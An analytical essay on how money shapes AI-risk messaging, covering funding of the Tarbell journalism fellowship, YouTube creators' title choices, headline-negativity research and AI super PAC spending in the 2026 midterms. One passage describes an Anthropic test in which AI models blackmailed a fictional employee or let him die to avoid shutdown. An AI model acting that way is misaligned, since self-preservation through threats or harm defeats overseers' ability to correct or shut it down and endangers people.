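In the autumn of 2025, NBC News reported that OpenAI had made legal threats against nonprofits that criticised it. According to Tani, OpenAI complained privately to NBC about who had paid for the story. The author was a Tarbell fellow, and Tarbell's funders included FLI, one of the groups in the story. NBC then added a disclosure to the article.

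NBC should have disclosed the link from the start, but the link was weak. FLI's $150,000 was about 2% of what Tarbell had received by then, and it was for Tarbell's reporting grants, which are separate from the fellowship that paid the NBC reporter. OpenAI does not seem to have disputed the facts in the story, and it declined to comment to Tani.

Tarbell's director, Cillian Crosson, replied that fellows and their newsrooms have complete autonomy and that Tarbell "never directs coverage, assignments, or angles". People at Bloomberg, NBC and the parent company of *The Verge* also told Tani that their own editors supervise the fellows. Tani found that fellows had written some stories favorable to AI and others critical of OpenAI and Anthropic. The stories critical of Anthropic are useful evidence of independence, because Tarbell's two largest funders, Moskovitz and Tallinn, invested in the company.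 Tani still thought editors should hesitate before taking in reporters paid by an organisation with a point of view. His employer, Semafor, had taken a Tarbell fellow but ended the arrangement after several weeks without publishing any of the fellow's work.

A year later critics accused Tarbell of coordinating coverage. Amuse on X's *Who Paid the Journalists Who Demanded Jensen Huang Resign?* (2026) notes that Transformer's editor called for the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive on 9 November, and that four Tarbell fellows published articles on the affair in four outlets the next day. But the *New York Times* had broken the story twelve days earlier, without a Tarbell reporter. Tarbell had 24 fellows in newsrooms, all hired to cover AI, so it is unsurprising that several were writing about a crisis at the largest AI chipmaker. In Amuse on X's summaries of the four articles, one attacked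 Huang's conduct, two discussed the consequences and one explained who someone involved was. None of the summaries includes a demand for Huang to resign.

Amuse on X makes a better point about sources. Two of the four articles quoted the same expert, whose think tank, like Tarbell, lists Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its supporters. A note at the end of an article saying who funds the reporter's salary would not tell readers that the same donors support the expert's think tank. Editors could fix this by asking experts who funds them.

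### Guesswork and renewal

Coefficient has called its share of the field's funding a problem, and its share of Tarbell's funding is even higher. Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* records $26.0 million in grants since 2022, of which Coefficient gave 89% and Tallinn 8%. Coefficient's grants grew from about $1 million in 2023 to $5.3 million over the next two years and $16.8 million in February 2026. No other funder on the list could replace that last grant, so Tarbell has a strong reason to avoid a quarrel with Coefficient, even if nobody at Coefficient ever mentions an article.

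The Tarbell Center has shown that it will turn down small sums. In September 2026 it returned $28,650 raised through Manifund, about 0.1% of its recorded income, because Manifund had hired Caroline Ellison, who had pleaded guilty to fraud over the collapse of FTX. The money included $10,000 recommended by Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing group Apollo Research. Several Tarbell journalists had interviewed him, so a source was helping to fund the programme that paid them. He praised the journalists for asking critical questions and making few factual errors, and said he did not mean that they shared his opinions.

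There is some evidence against self-censorship at Tarbell. Transformer published Holly Elmore's accusation against Coefficient, which a publication afraid of its main funder could easily have left out. But outsiders can see only the stories that appeared, so they can't tell whether others were dropped.

The dependence is stronger for a creator without a newsroom. Singh reports that 60% of Frame's first fellows later received funding or contracts from groups such as FLI, ControlAI and BlueDot. Mateus De Sousa, whose average views rose tenfold to 200,000 during the fellowship, got a year's support from FLI. A fellow who hoped for the same would have noticed during the eight-week fellowship which groups were hiring and what they thought about AI. The pressure is explicit in FLI's religious grants, because FLI commits only the first year's money, even for a three-year project, and later payments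 are at its discretion.

People with another income are freer to disagree with a funder. Hank Green, whose science channel ran an episode sponsored by ControlAI, told the Inquirer that he leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us". Green has millions of viewers and does not need ControlAI's money, but a new creator who said the same might worry about the next grant, especially if donors adopted Abramovitch's formula, which scores a video higher when its message matches their views.

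Applicants' guesses about what funders want are hard to detect because applicants have no reason to write them down, but interviews can help. Martin Scott, Mel Bunce and Kate Wright interviewed more than 70 people for *Foundation Funding and the Boundaries of Journalism* (2019), a study of nonprofit international news. They found that foundations did not try to influence content directly, but that the funding led journalists to concentrate on a few topics, write longer pieces outside the main news agenda and spend time showing that their work had an effect. Most nonprofit newsrooms depend heavily on foundations, according to *Funding the News*, a working paper from Harvard and Northeastern universities, so this pattern is probably common well beyond AI.

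### How patrons changed other movements

J. Craig Jenkins and Craig Eckert studied foundation grants to the American civil rights movement in *Channeling Black Insurgency* (1986). Foundations mostly gave after black protest had grown, so their money did not create the movement. They preferred moderate organisations with professional staff, which relied more on lawsuits, lobbying and voter registration than on marches and sit-ins. Jenkins and Eckert called this "channelling". They did not think channelling explained the movement's decline, and they credited the professional groups with helping to secure what the protesters had won.

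Megan Ming Francis gives patrons a bigger role in *The Price of Civil Rights* (2019). In the early 1920s the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) put much of its effort into stopping lynching and mob violence. It then sought money from the Garland Fund, a left-wing foundation, and over several years its priorities moved towards a legal campaign against segregated education. Francis calls this "movement capture". The new goal was worthy, and the campaign eventually led to the Supreme Court's 1954 ruling against segregated schools, but she argues that the struggle against racial violence suffered. James Weldon Johnson, who led the NAACP for most of the decade, also sat on the fund's board, so it is hard to separate the organisation's judgement from the patron's. The same difficulty arises in AI safety, where people who speak publicly about the risks help evaluate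 one another's grants.

Coefficient's record resembles what Jenkins and Eckert found. It pays mainly for research, training and policy work, and its rejection of PauseAI fits their account of patrons who prefer professionals to protesters. On this evidence, large foundations are more likely to make a movement respectable than louder, the reverse of what David Sacks and the Dossier allege. FLI, by contrast, pays for mass communication and has called for a halt to the race for superintelligence. AI donors also arrived much earlier in their movement's development than the civil rights foundations did. Civil rights groups already had members and churches behind them when the large grants came, while most AI safety groups have never had a mass membership that could object to a change of direction.

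### A test of funders' influence

The cases above show funders choosing people and subjects, but none contains evidence that a funder dictated a conclusion. A study of articles could show whether funding also changes how reporters treat a subject.

Researchers would collect articles about AI that the same reporters wrote before, during and after a period of funding. They would remove the names, outlets and disclosure lines, then give the articles in random order to readers who did not know which ones a funder had supported. The readers would record the subject of each article, score its alarm from 0 to 10, count the sceptics and believers quoted, and check a sample of factual claims. Different explanations predict different results:

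- If funders only choose people who already agree with them, a reporter's articles should look the same with and without the money.
- If the terms matter, the subjects should change, but articles on the same subject should be no more alarmed than before.
- If reporters are trying to please the funder, the tone should change within a subject, most of all when a decision about renewal is near.

AI news has become more alarming since 2025, so the researchers would also need to compare the fellows with unfunded reporters on the same beat. Suppose the fellows' average score rose from 4 to 5.5 and their unfunded colleagues' rose from 4 to 5. The funding would then account for only half a point of the fellows' increase. If individual changes in score had a standard deviation of one point, researchers comparing 24 fellows with 24 colleagues could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.8 points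 or more. To detect half a point, they would need about 63 people in each group, or nearly three years of fellows at Tarbell's present size.

Kai Williams, a reporter at the newsletter Understanding AI, would make a good case study. Tarbell paid for his work there until the newsletter hired him, according to its announcement to subscribers, *We're building a different kind of AI newsroom*. Because only the source of his pay changed, a shift in his subjects or tone would be easier to interpret than one that came with a new editor.

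The study could still be misleading if Tarbell picked reporters who were about to become more worried anyway. To rule that out, researchers could compare applicants who barely won a grant with those who barely missed one, since the two groups should be very similar. Tarbell's judges already score the applications, so it could give an outside researcher the scores and the applicants' later articles with the names removed.

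## Whether audiences reward alarm over accuracy

A messenger who earns a living from views or subscriptions has to please an audience as well as any funders, and that audience may prefer a frightening story to a careful one. Drew Spartz gave an example at the Berkeley event for creators. A video on his YouTube channel, AI Species, about an Anthropic experiment in which AI models resorted to blackmail to avoid a shutdown, did poorly at first. Spartz then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", and the video reached 10 million views, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported.

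### Whether the new title was fair

Anthropic tested 16 models from several companies in fictional scenarios that left them few options, according to Fortune (2025). *AI's go rogue in the service of self-preservation* (Playing in the World Game, 2025) includes a video transcript that describes two of the scenarios. In the first, a model reads company emails and learns that an employee called Kyle Johnson is having an affair and will shut the model down at 5 p.m. Claude and Gemini threatened to reveal the affair more than 95% of the time. In the second, an accident traps the employee in a server room as the oxygen runs low, and the model can cancel the alert that would bring help. Claude Opus and GPT-4.1 left him to die more than half the time, and three other models did so more than 90% of the time.

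The video's title is now "It Begins: An AI Literally Attempted Murder To Avoid Shutdown", according to Social Discovery's *Species*, a page of channel statistics. "Attempted murder" is a defensible description of the story, because the model stops a rescue knowing that the man will die. Peter Salib, a law professor, also used the word "murder" in a commentary on the results. "Literally" is much harder to defend, since the employee did not exist, and the title doesn't mention a test. Spartz makes the murder claim 16 seconds into the video and explains at 39 seconds that it was an experiment. Someone who saw only the title could easily believe that an AI system had nearly killed a real person.

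The old title, which Spartz's list of references, *Sources for No, Seriously, an AI Blackmailed a Researcher To Avoid Shutdown*, apparently preserves, was not much more accurate. It also leaves out the test, and it wrongly describes the victim as a researcher. The new title is much more alarming and slightly less accurate.

A more serious problem is that Spartz calls the prompts "totally neutral" in the script. Fox 5 NY's *AI willing to let humans die, blackmail to avoid shutdown, report finds* quotes Anthropic's own summary that current systems are "generally not eager to cause harm" and that the models did so "when we closed off ethical options". The video omits this caveat. But if Spartz changed only the title, the caveat was also missing when the video flopped, so the omission can't explain its later success.

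The new title may not explain all of it either. Spartz seems to have changed more than one word, and YouTube sometimes starts recommending an old video for reasons its maker never learns. Nobody showed the two titles to similar viewers at the same time.

### What the change could be worth

Spartz has earned $4 to $7 per thousand views from advertising, so 10 million views would bring in $40,000 to $70,000. The lower end is more likely, perhaps $43,000, because longer videos earn more per view and this one lasts only a little over 13 minutes. If the video would have stopped at 100,000 views without the new title, it would have earned about $430, so the new title would account for nearly all the income.

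This is an illustration, not a record of what Spartz was paid. It also leaves out new subscribers, who make later videos more valuable to sponsors. The $43,000 is more than a fifth of the channel's costs in Abramovitch's study, and few other changes to a finished video could earn as much with so little work.

An equally frightening title could have been accurate, for example "In a Test, AI Left a Man to Die to Avoid Shutdown". If that title had drawn the same 10 million views, the audience would have rewarded the alarm, and the exaggeration would have added no views. Spartz's experience doesn't show how much alarm and exaggeration each contributed.

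### Experiments with headlines

The best general evidence comes from Upworthy, a website famous in the 2010s for its enticing headlines. Its editors wrote several headlines for each story, showed them to visitors at random and counted the clicks. In *Negativity drives online news consumption*, Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023) analysed trials from January 2013 to April 2015, having registered their predictions before they received the main data. Excluding trials that did not compare headlines left 12,448 trials with 53,699 headlines, which Upworthy had shown 205 million times.

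The study used a standard word list to count the positive and negative words in each headline. In a headline of average length (about 15 words), each negative word raised the share of people who clicked by 2.3%, and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. The average headline drew clicks from 1.39% of the people who saw it, so one more negative word would raise that to about 1.42%, or three extra clicks for every 10,000 people. That difference matters to a site with millions of visitors, but it is far too small to make an unpopular headline popular.

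People who quote the result also tend to overestimate how much it has to do with doom. The most common negative words in the trials were "wrong", "bad" and "awful". Robertson and colleagues found that words linked to sadness raised clicks slightly, while words linked to fear lowered them, contrary to their prediction. Words linked to anger had no clear effect. "Blackmail" and "murder" are both negative, so a count of negative words would not predict that one title would outperform the other.

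Headlines can still make a big difference that a word count misses. In one of the trials, 0.92% of readers clicked on a headline that asked them to imagine being raped at work, while 0.21% clicked on another for the same story that asked people who support the troops to spare 12 minutes. The first was more disturbing, but it also told readers much more about the story. On YouTube, which recommends videos that people click on and keep watching, a fourfold advantage could grow much larger.

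Two later checks support the main finding. Matias (2024), who helped publish the Upworthy data, reported that a technical fault had probably spoiled the random assignment in 22% of the trials. When Robertson's team left those trials out, the results were nearly identical. Reiss and Roggenkamp (2025), in *A Comment on "Negativity Drives Online News Consumption"*, used two AI language models to judge what each headline meant instead of counting words. They also found that negative headlines drew more clicks, but they did not find that positive ones drew fewer.

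The bigger doubt is whether Upworthy's visitors resemble other readers. *Rethinking the Negativity Bias Online*, an undated preprint, covers more than 150,000 headline experiments, including tests on 398 news sites around the world. On average, negative wording made no difference on those sites, but its effect varied widely between them. Further experiments with 8,369 people traced the variation to what readers wanted. People looking for credible news suspected that a negative headline was trying to manipulate them and were less inclined to read on, even when the subject was important, while people reading for enjoyment were sometimes more inclined to read on. This suggests that a title that attracts an audience to AI Species could put off readers of a newsletter for congressional staff.

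*Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* (2024) compares 95,282 articles from four American and British news sites with posts on Facebook and Twitter. Users were 1.91 times as likely to share links to negative articles. That difference is much larger than the one in the Upworthy trials, which measured clicks, but the articles were not randomly assigned, and people may share bad news more because it is more important. Robertson and colleagues suggest that fear and anger may matter more when people choose what to share than when they read in private. If so, a messenger who depends on shares would have more reason to frighten people than one who depends on regular readers.

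Alarm may also lose its effect with repetition. Upworthy's headlines drew far fewer clicks late in the period than at the start, and the fall was much larger than any effect of negative words. Robertson's team thinks the site's style worked best while it was new. *The Paradox of Negative News* argues that bad news attracts people at first but that repeated exposure may drive them away. A channel that claims every month that an AI takeover has begun could lose its audience in the same way.

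### Telling subscribers what they already believe

Headline trials measure single clicks, while a newsletter needs people to keep paying. The economists Sendhil Mullainathan and Andrei Shleifer described that situation in *The Market for News* (2005). In their model, readers dislike slant, meaning any gap between the report and the evidence, but they also dislike reports that contradict what they believe. A reader's dissatisfaction is

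a × (report − evidence)² + c × (report − belief)²

where a is how much the reader cares about accuracy and c is how much the reader cares about confirmation. The report that keeps this reader happiest is a weighted average of the two:

report = (a × evidence + c × belief) ÷ (a + c)

Suppose a newsletter's subscribers care equally about accuracy and having their beliefs confirmed, and they put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 25%, the median that AI safety leaders gave in February 2026. A rival newsletter's subscribers put it at 1%. The table shows what each newsletter would report if it wrote only to please its subscribers.

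| Subscribers' belief | Report if the evidence supports 5% | Report if the evidence supports 40% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 15% | 32.5% |
| 1% | 3% | 20.5% |

The newsletter with worried subscribers exaggerates the danger in the first case and understates it in the second. The model therefore predicts that audiences reward agreement rather than always rewarding alarm, and that a writer whose readers are already frightened will be slow to report news that is much better or much worse than they expect. If subscribers cared three times as much about accuracy as about confirmation, the first figure in the table would fall from 15% to 10%.

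Competition does not necessarily reduce slant. If all readers hold the same belief, a second newsletter lowers the price but writes with the same slant. If their beliefs differ, two paid newsletters move apart to avoid competing on price for the same readers. In the simplest version of this model, each aims one and a half times as far from the middle as the most extreme readers are. If readers' estimates of the risk are spread evenly between 10% and 30%, one newsletter would write as if its readers believed 5% and the other as if they believed 35%. A single newsletter trying to keep everyone would aim at 20%. Free publications don't compete on price, so this reason for moving apart doesn't apply to them.

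In practice, some subscribers count for more than others. The beliefs of the largest donor to *Doom Debates*, for example, matter far more to the show's income than the average viewer's do. The model is also a poor guide to motives, because worried people subscribe to worried writers. A writer who never thought about money would still end up agreeing with the audience.

### What holds exaggeration back

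A newsletter that AI researchers and officials read would lose its value to them if it often misdescribed experiments. Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro's *Media Bias and Reputation* (2006) suggests that this pressure works better when readers soon learn the truth. In its model, readers who can't judge a source directly tend to trust one that agrees with them, which gives the source a reason to slant its reports, but quick feedback weakens that reason. An expert can check a claim about an Anthropic experiment the same day, but nobody can check a forecast of extinction by 2100 that soon, so experts restrain exaggeration about experiments much more than about the distant future.

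Spartz makes checking easier with a list that matches 25 passages in the video to papers, articles and talks, but he cites a *Newsweek* article for the murder claim rather than Anthropic's paper.

Donors who care about fidelity have less power than it seems. Under Abramovitch's formula, if a new title raised a video's views from 100,000 to 10 million and each viewer watched for as long as before, its fidelity score would have to fall by 99% to cancel the gain. Donors could better discourage misleading titles by refusing to pay for videos below a minimum standard.

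Some advertisers avoid appearing next to violence or death, so "murder" in a title is more likely to put them off than "blackmail". For Spartz, any loss of advertisers would have to be enormous to outweigh a hundredfold increase in views.

A broad audience may restrain a creator more than a sponsor does. Hank Green's personal channel has run unsponsored interviews with critics of AI hype, with Senator Bernie Sanders and with a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Green told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he wanted viewers to hear a variety of opinions. Mullainathan and Shleifer's model would also predict a position near the middle for someone with millions of viewers who disagree about AI.

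### Writers who attack the warnings

The same incentives apply to people who think the warnings are exaggerated. Readers who enjoy hearing that AI doom is a racket are unlikely to pay to read that the danger is real. In the table's example, the newsletter this audience buys understates the danger in both cases. Its writers may be as sincere as the people they criticise, but they too earn more by not changing their minds.

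Critics also use alarming titles, such as *AI Panic* and "The Missionaries of AI Doom", though the threat is a network of rich donors rather than a machine.

Sahil Bloom, who writes a popular newsletter, attributes the spread of the "AI Doom narrative" to a "Negativity Doom Loop", citing the finding that each negative word raises clicks by 2.3%. The finding doesn't support his explanation, because the effect is small and the same analysis found that fearful words reduced clicks.

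In a small example of selection, the Genetic Literacy Project, a site about biotechnology, republished part of the Inquirer's report on AI creators, "Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity". The headline of its excerpt, *AI doomsday projections*, raises the question of whether social media will "make the panic worse". The excerpt keeps the statement that most experts see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to humanity, and an OpenAI executive's claim that "doomers" were to blame for an attack on Sam Altman's home. It also keeps the safety groups' belief that fast progress should make the public more receptive. But it omits a finding that would have made "panic" hard to justify. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans working on AI safety, found that the public ranks existential risk lowest among its possible concerns about AI.

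### From titles to arguments

The evidence is strongest for titles, and the pressure on them is not specific to AI. Researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development examined about 40 million English-language news headlines from two decades and found a shift towards a more click-worthy style, according to the Max Planck Society's *Online headlines shift from concise to click-worthy*. Campaign groups have adopted this style too, because they need people to click even though they don't need advertising income. ControlAI, for example, has worked with creators on videos with titles such as "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You".

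Audiences may also affect the choice of topic. Spartz has moved from news about the AI industry towards stories, including imagined takeovers, and told the creators in Berkeley that such stories evoke "the most primal caveman emotion". In May 2026 he published "The First 48 Hours of an AI Civil War - A Realistic Scenario". Viewers can check the accuracy of a video about an experiment by reading the paper, but they have no such source for an imagined war. Still, one creator's change of direction is weak evidence about the whole field. *Exploring Societal Concerns and Perceptions of AI* (Omeonga wa Kayembe, 2025) examines information about 157 YouTube videos on AI and reports recurring themes including privacy, jobs, misinformation and optimism. These suggest that present concerns can attract creators too, though a list of themes can't show which ones pay best.

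For an experiment reported in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), Hou, Hao and colleagues paid Americans a fixed sum to read several pages about AI, and analysed 815 responses. Most participants read neutral explanations, some worded to make AI sound human and some not, and the wording had little or no effect on their opinions. Another 97 people read articles about catastrophic risks, and their views changed substantially. Language that makes AI sound like a person, such as "attempted murder", may therefore help to attract viewers without doing much to persuade them. But the participants did not choose what to read, and the researchers did not compare accurate warnings with exaggerated ones.

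None of these studies tests whether income from an audience changes a messenger's arguments. In the Upworthy trials, the story stayed the same while the headline changed, and Spartz's video probably stayed the same too. A writer might respond to subscribers by raising an estimate of the danger, dropping a caveat or ignoring a reassuring result, but click counts would not reveal any of these changes. Omitting the caveat about Anthropic's experiment is the kind of change to look for, but Spartz left it out before the video drew its audience.

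## Whether paid campaigns change public opinion

Campaigners on both sides of the AI debate have paid for views, advertising and help for candidates. It is much easier to count what they bought than to find out whether any of it changed what people think about AI, because people can watch a frightening video to the end without changing their minds.

### Buying an audience

ControlAI gets far more views from videos it sponsors than from its own YouTube channel. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, all the videos on its channel drew just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026. One paid collaboration with another creator drew 1.6 million, and an episode of Hank Green's *SciShow* that ControlAI sponsored drew 1.8 million. At the usual sponsorship rate of $30,000 to $70,000 per million views, the two videos would have cost between $100,000 and $240,000.

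The Future of Life Institute (FLI) also advertises, but grant records do not show how much it spends, so it is harder to compare.

Build American AI campaigns against strict AI rules and does not have to name its donors. In the spring of 2026, marketing agencies offered influencers deals such as $5,000 per TikTok video to spread its message. Taylor Lorenz, a journalist who covers paid political influencers, received one of the offers and described the campaign in *WIRED*, as the newsletter Obsolete recounts. An employee of one agency told her the goal was to shift the debate subtly by presenting China's progress in AI as a danger to Americans, which is different from telling them that AI is safe.

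ControlAI cites an average YouTube advertising price of $9 per thousand views, at which $5,000 would buy about 550,000 views. Few TikTok videos get that many, so the offer made sense only if a familiar face persuades people better than an advertisement does. There is some evidence that the message is weak. The pollster David Shor, whom Mowshowitz quotes, found that large majorities in both parties wanted immediate government action on AI even after his survey reminded them of the risk from China. But one reminder in a survey is much less exposure than months of videos.

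Lorenz and Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, which monitors the AI industry, also linked Build American AI to two accounts on X that seemed to oppose each other. One was called "Doomers are dumb". The other, "John Doomer", posted violent language and claimed that an AI apocalypse was less than 12 months away. If the link is real, opponents of the warnings produced some of the most extreme ones, and a researcher who counted alarming posts would wrongly attribute these to people worried about AI.

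### Money in the midterms

Much more money went into the US midterm elections of November 2026, mostly through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but not give to candidates. The two dominant networks were Leading the Future, which wants a single federal framework that would override stricter state laws, and Public First, which wants stronger safeguards. Each has one committee for Democrats, one for Republicans and a nonprofit that can keep its donors secret. Leading the Future's nonprofit is Build American AI, and Public First's is Public First Action.

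| | Leading the Future | Public First |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main sources of money | Andreessen Horowitz; Greg and Anna Brockman | Anthropic, its chief executive and staff |
| Money raised, by the widest count | $125 million in the second half of 2025 | more than $80 million by June 2026 |
| Money spent, by the widest count | at least $54 million | more than $63 million |
| Spending for or against federal candidates, from filings | $37.3 million | $26.4 million |
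| Spending on Alex Bores | $8.2 million against him | $15.0 million for him |
| Winners among the candidates for Congress it backed | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

The two sums people usually quote are both out of date. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) reported in February that Leading the Future planned to spend $125 million, but according to NOTUS, that is what the whole network had raised, including its nonprofits. Leading the Future itself reported receipts of $50.3 million for 2025. By 14 October 2026 the committee had raised $76 million, passed $47 million of it to other committees and still held almost $24 million, according to Libnanews' *Demokratisches Primat von 2028*. Anthropic's $20 million gift has since doubled, and according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*, the company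 has supplied half of all the money Public First Action has raised.

The election filings give firmer figures. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a database entry drawn from them, puts the network's spending at $37.3 million in 50 races, which is 30% of the well-known $125 million. For Public First, Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* shows $18.5 million from the Democratic committee up to 1 December, and Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC* shows $7.9 million from the Republican one. These totals cover only spending for or against particular federal candidates. The wider counts come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, and the count for Public First is the group's own. Part of the difference is spending that the filing totals leave out. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on Byron Donalds, who was running for governor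 of Florida, and Public First gave $3 million to a separate committee supporting Scott Wiener, who wrote California's AI safety law.

The donors are a small group. Andreessen Horowitz and the Brockmans supplied $75 million of the $80.8 million that Leading the Future's committees raised. On the other side, Citation Needed's *Public First* lists $1 million from Amodei and $2.2 million from five other people at Anthropic, including Jan Leike, who resigned from OpenAI in 2024 and accused it in a post of neglecting safety.

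### What the election results can show

Leading the Future's candidates won 85% of the time and Public First's 59%, but Leading the Future spent much of its money on people who were going to win anyway. *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) summarises The Intercept's analysis of the filings, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), and reports that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. Both networks preferred primaries. According to CNBC, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future supported had won their primaries by July, as had everyone Public First supported except Bores.

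Leading the Future mostly lost the close races it entered. Its network spent $5.2 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, where Donald Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. She lost with 46.5% of the vote, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, which also lists two Republican House candidates who lost after the network spent more than $500,000 on each. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts", as Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

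The losses are weak evidence for that, because Republicans lost almost everywhere. PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard* compares outside groups by the share of their general-election money that backed a winner. The share was 44% for all groups together. It was 3% of $345 million for SLF PAC, the main Republican committee for Senate races, and 100% of $281 million for the Democrats' WinSenate. These shares don't measure how persuasive the advertisements were. Leading the Future spent $18.8 million supporting Republicans and $10.3 million supporting Democrats, so it was bound to look bad in a year like this one.

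Public First's Republican committee had the same problem. In Florida's 25th district it spent $857,000 supporting Scott Singer and $740,000 opposing another Republican. Singer won the nomination, then lost to the Democrat Jared Moskowitz, whom Leading the Future had backed with more than $300,000 in the primaries, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*. Which group succeeded in this race therefore depends on whether one counts nominations or seats.

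### The Bores race

The two networks fought hardest over the Democratic primary in New York's 12th district, in Manhattan, putting more than a third of their spending on federal candidates into that race. One of the candidates was Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law. Other groups that favor safeguards brought the total in support of him to about $19 million, according to Fortune (2026). A congressional district has roughly 770,000 residents, so the two networks alone spent about $30 per resident. ControlAI hopes for a budget of $50 million a year, which would be about 20 cents per American adult.

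Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who won with 39% and promised in his victory speech not to take his cues from either company. Leading the Future could claim that its $8 million had worked, although Bores's supporters outspent it by about two to one. During the race, each side showed Transformer a poll suggesting that its own money was making a difference. Public First's poll had Bores on 20%, one point ahead of Lasher. Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race* concluded that it was unclear whether the $2.55 million spent by then was having any effect.

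The clearest effect of the fight was on other donors. Public First Action raised $20 million in ten days around the primary, which its organisers attributed to anger at Leading the Future's spending, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Brockman had planned to give Leading the Future a second $25 million but backed out after OpenAI's employees objected. Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor Leading the Future had named, said he would not give again. Bores thought the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". He has an obvious reason to think so, but Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) also concluded that the industry's money had made AI more visible to voters. If they are right, the industry's campaign for lighter rules helped draw attention to the case against its own position.

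### Advertisements about something else

Many of the advertisements bought with this money did not argue about AI, although most discussion of the spending assumes they did. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026), a report for the investigative group Bellingcat, examined more than 300 online video campaigns. In ads that gave voters no information about AI, Leading the Future's network praised Ben McAdams, a Democrat in Utah, because he "fought back against MAGA", Trump's political movement, and Chris Gober, a Republican in Texas, as a "MAGA warrior".

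The network rarely presented the industry's opinion of AI to voters, so nobody can use the election results to judge whether voters accepted it. This approach makes sense if the network wanted friends in Congress more than it wanted to change the public's views. The crypto industry's super PAC had used the same approach in earlier elections, with attacks that never mentioned crypto.

The network also can't be sure that the politicians it backs will support its positions. McAdams, one of its top beneficiaries, wants "federal guardrails" and has said that AI could cure cancer but "could also destroy our kids". Donalds came out for state regulation that the network's funders oppose. Public First's candidates are equally free to change their minds.

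### Polls and events since 2022

If campaigns change opinion, polls should shift when campaign spending changes. The best long series comes from the Pew Research Center, which has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The first four rows of the table show the share who were more concerned than excited. The later rows use other measures, so they do not continue the series.

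| Date | Event | Nearest measure of opinion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| November 2022 | FTX collapses, and grants it had promised disappear; OpenAI releases ChatGPT | 38% in December, up from 37% a year earlier |
| March to May 2023 | open letter on a pause, statement on extinction, Hinton leaves Google | 52% in August |
| May 2024 | Jan Leike leaves OpenAI | 51% in August |
| September 2025 | *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | 50% in June, before the book |
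| February 2026 | Mrinank Sharma leaves Anthropic | opposition to data centres becomes a majority in February and March |
| July 2026 | the Hugging Face breach | part of a slow rise over the year in AI's importance to voters |
| September 2026 | Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic | AI's importance rises as much in a week as in the previous year |
| November 2026 | midterm elections | two-thirds of voters expect AI to do society more harm than good |

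Concern about AI rose by 14 points between December 2022 and August 2023, the only big change in Pew's series. The field had just lost FTX, one of its largest donors, so the timing counts against the view that donors created the concern. Concern apparently rose because people had started using ChatGPT and reading about it. The warnings of that spring may have contributed, though some of the most prominent cost very little. Concern then stayed level for two years while campaigners kept warning.

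Pew's question, however, covers every kind of worry, including jobs and cheating. Over roughly the same period, Ipsos found Americans slightly more positive about AI products. People can be more worried about a technology and also find it more useful, so neither series is a good substitute for a question about extinction asked in the same words since 2022.

### The Coxon post

Shor's finding about September 2026 is the most striking in the table because the year before Coxon's resignation included the publication of Soares and Yudkowsky's book, the Hugging Face breach, ControlAI's sponsored videos and almost all the networks' spending on primaries.

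The number of views can't explain the jump. Coxon's post drew more than 100 million views, but ControlAI puts its own reach in the United States at about 200 million paid and unpaid views, and no poll shows a jump afterward. At YouTube's average price, 100 million views would cost an advertiser about $900,000, less than the two networks spent on several candidates who are little known outside their districts. Obsolete uses the comparison to dismiss the idea that someone staged the reaction, and argues that if money could buy such a response, the AI industry would have a better image.

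In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) finds that Coxon's argument was not new and counts this as at least the fifth prominent resignation or joint statement over safety since 2023. One difference was that colleagues still at Anthropic confirmed what Coxon wrote. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team there, gave his own estimate of the danger, and another researcher called the account "broadly accurate". Within about two days, Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, had called the risk "scary as hell", and Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause development.

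The other difference was the audience. Data centres were not a political issue when Hinton left Google in 2023, and opinion on them was just starting to turn when Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026. By September, at least 71% of Americans opposed having one nearby, and 77% worried that data centres would raise their electricity bills. Lichtenberg thinks Coxon's warning reached people who were already angry with the industry. That seems right, but it doesn't explain why their anger turned into concern about extinction, which has little to do with electricity bills. He also considers an availability cascade, as described by Kuran and Sunstein. Chance plays a large part in that process, since a few early shares can decide which of two similar posts spreads.

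A series of polls can't separate these explanations. In September 2026 nearly every American could hear about the resignation, the breach, the senators' reactions and the election advertising, so there was no comparison group that had missed one of them. Public opinion can also drive funding, as when anger about the Bores race brought Public First its $20 million. And two polls of 1,000 people can differ by more than four points by chance, so an ordinary poll would miss the effect of a campaign that persuaded one adult in a hundred, or more than two million Americans.

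### Agreement and importance

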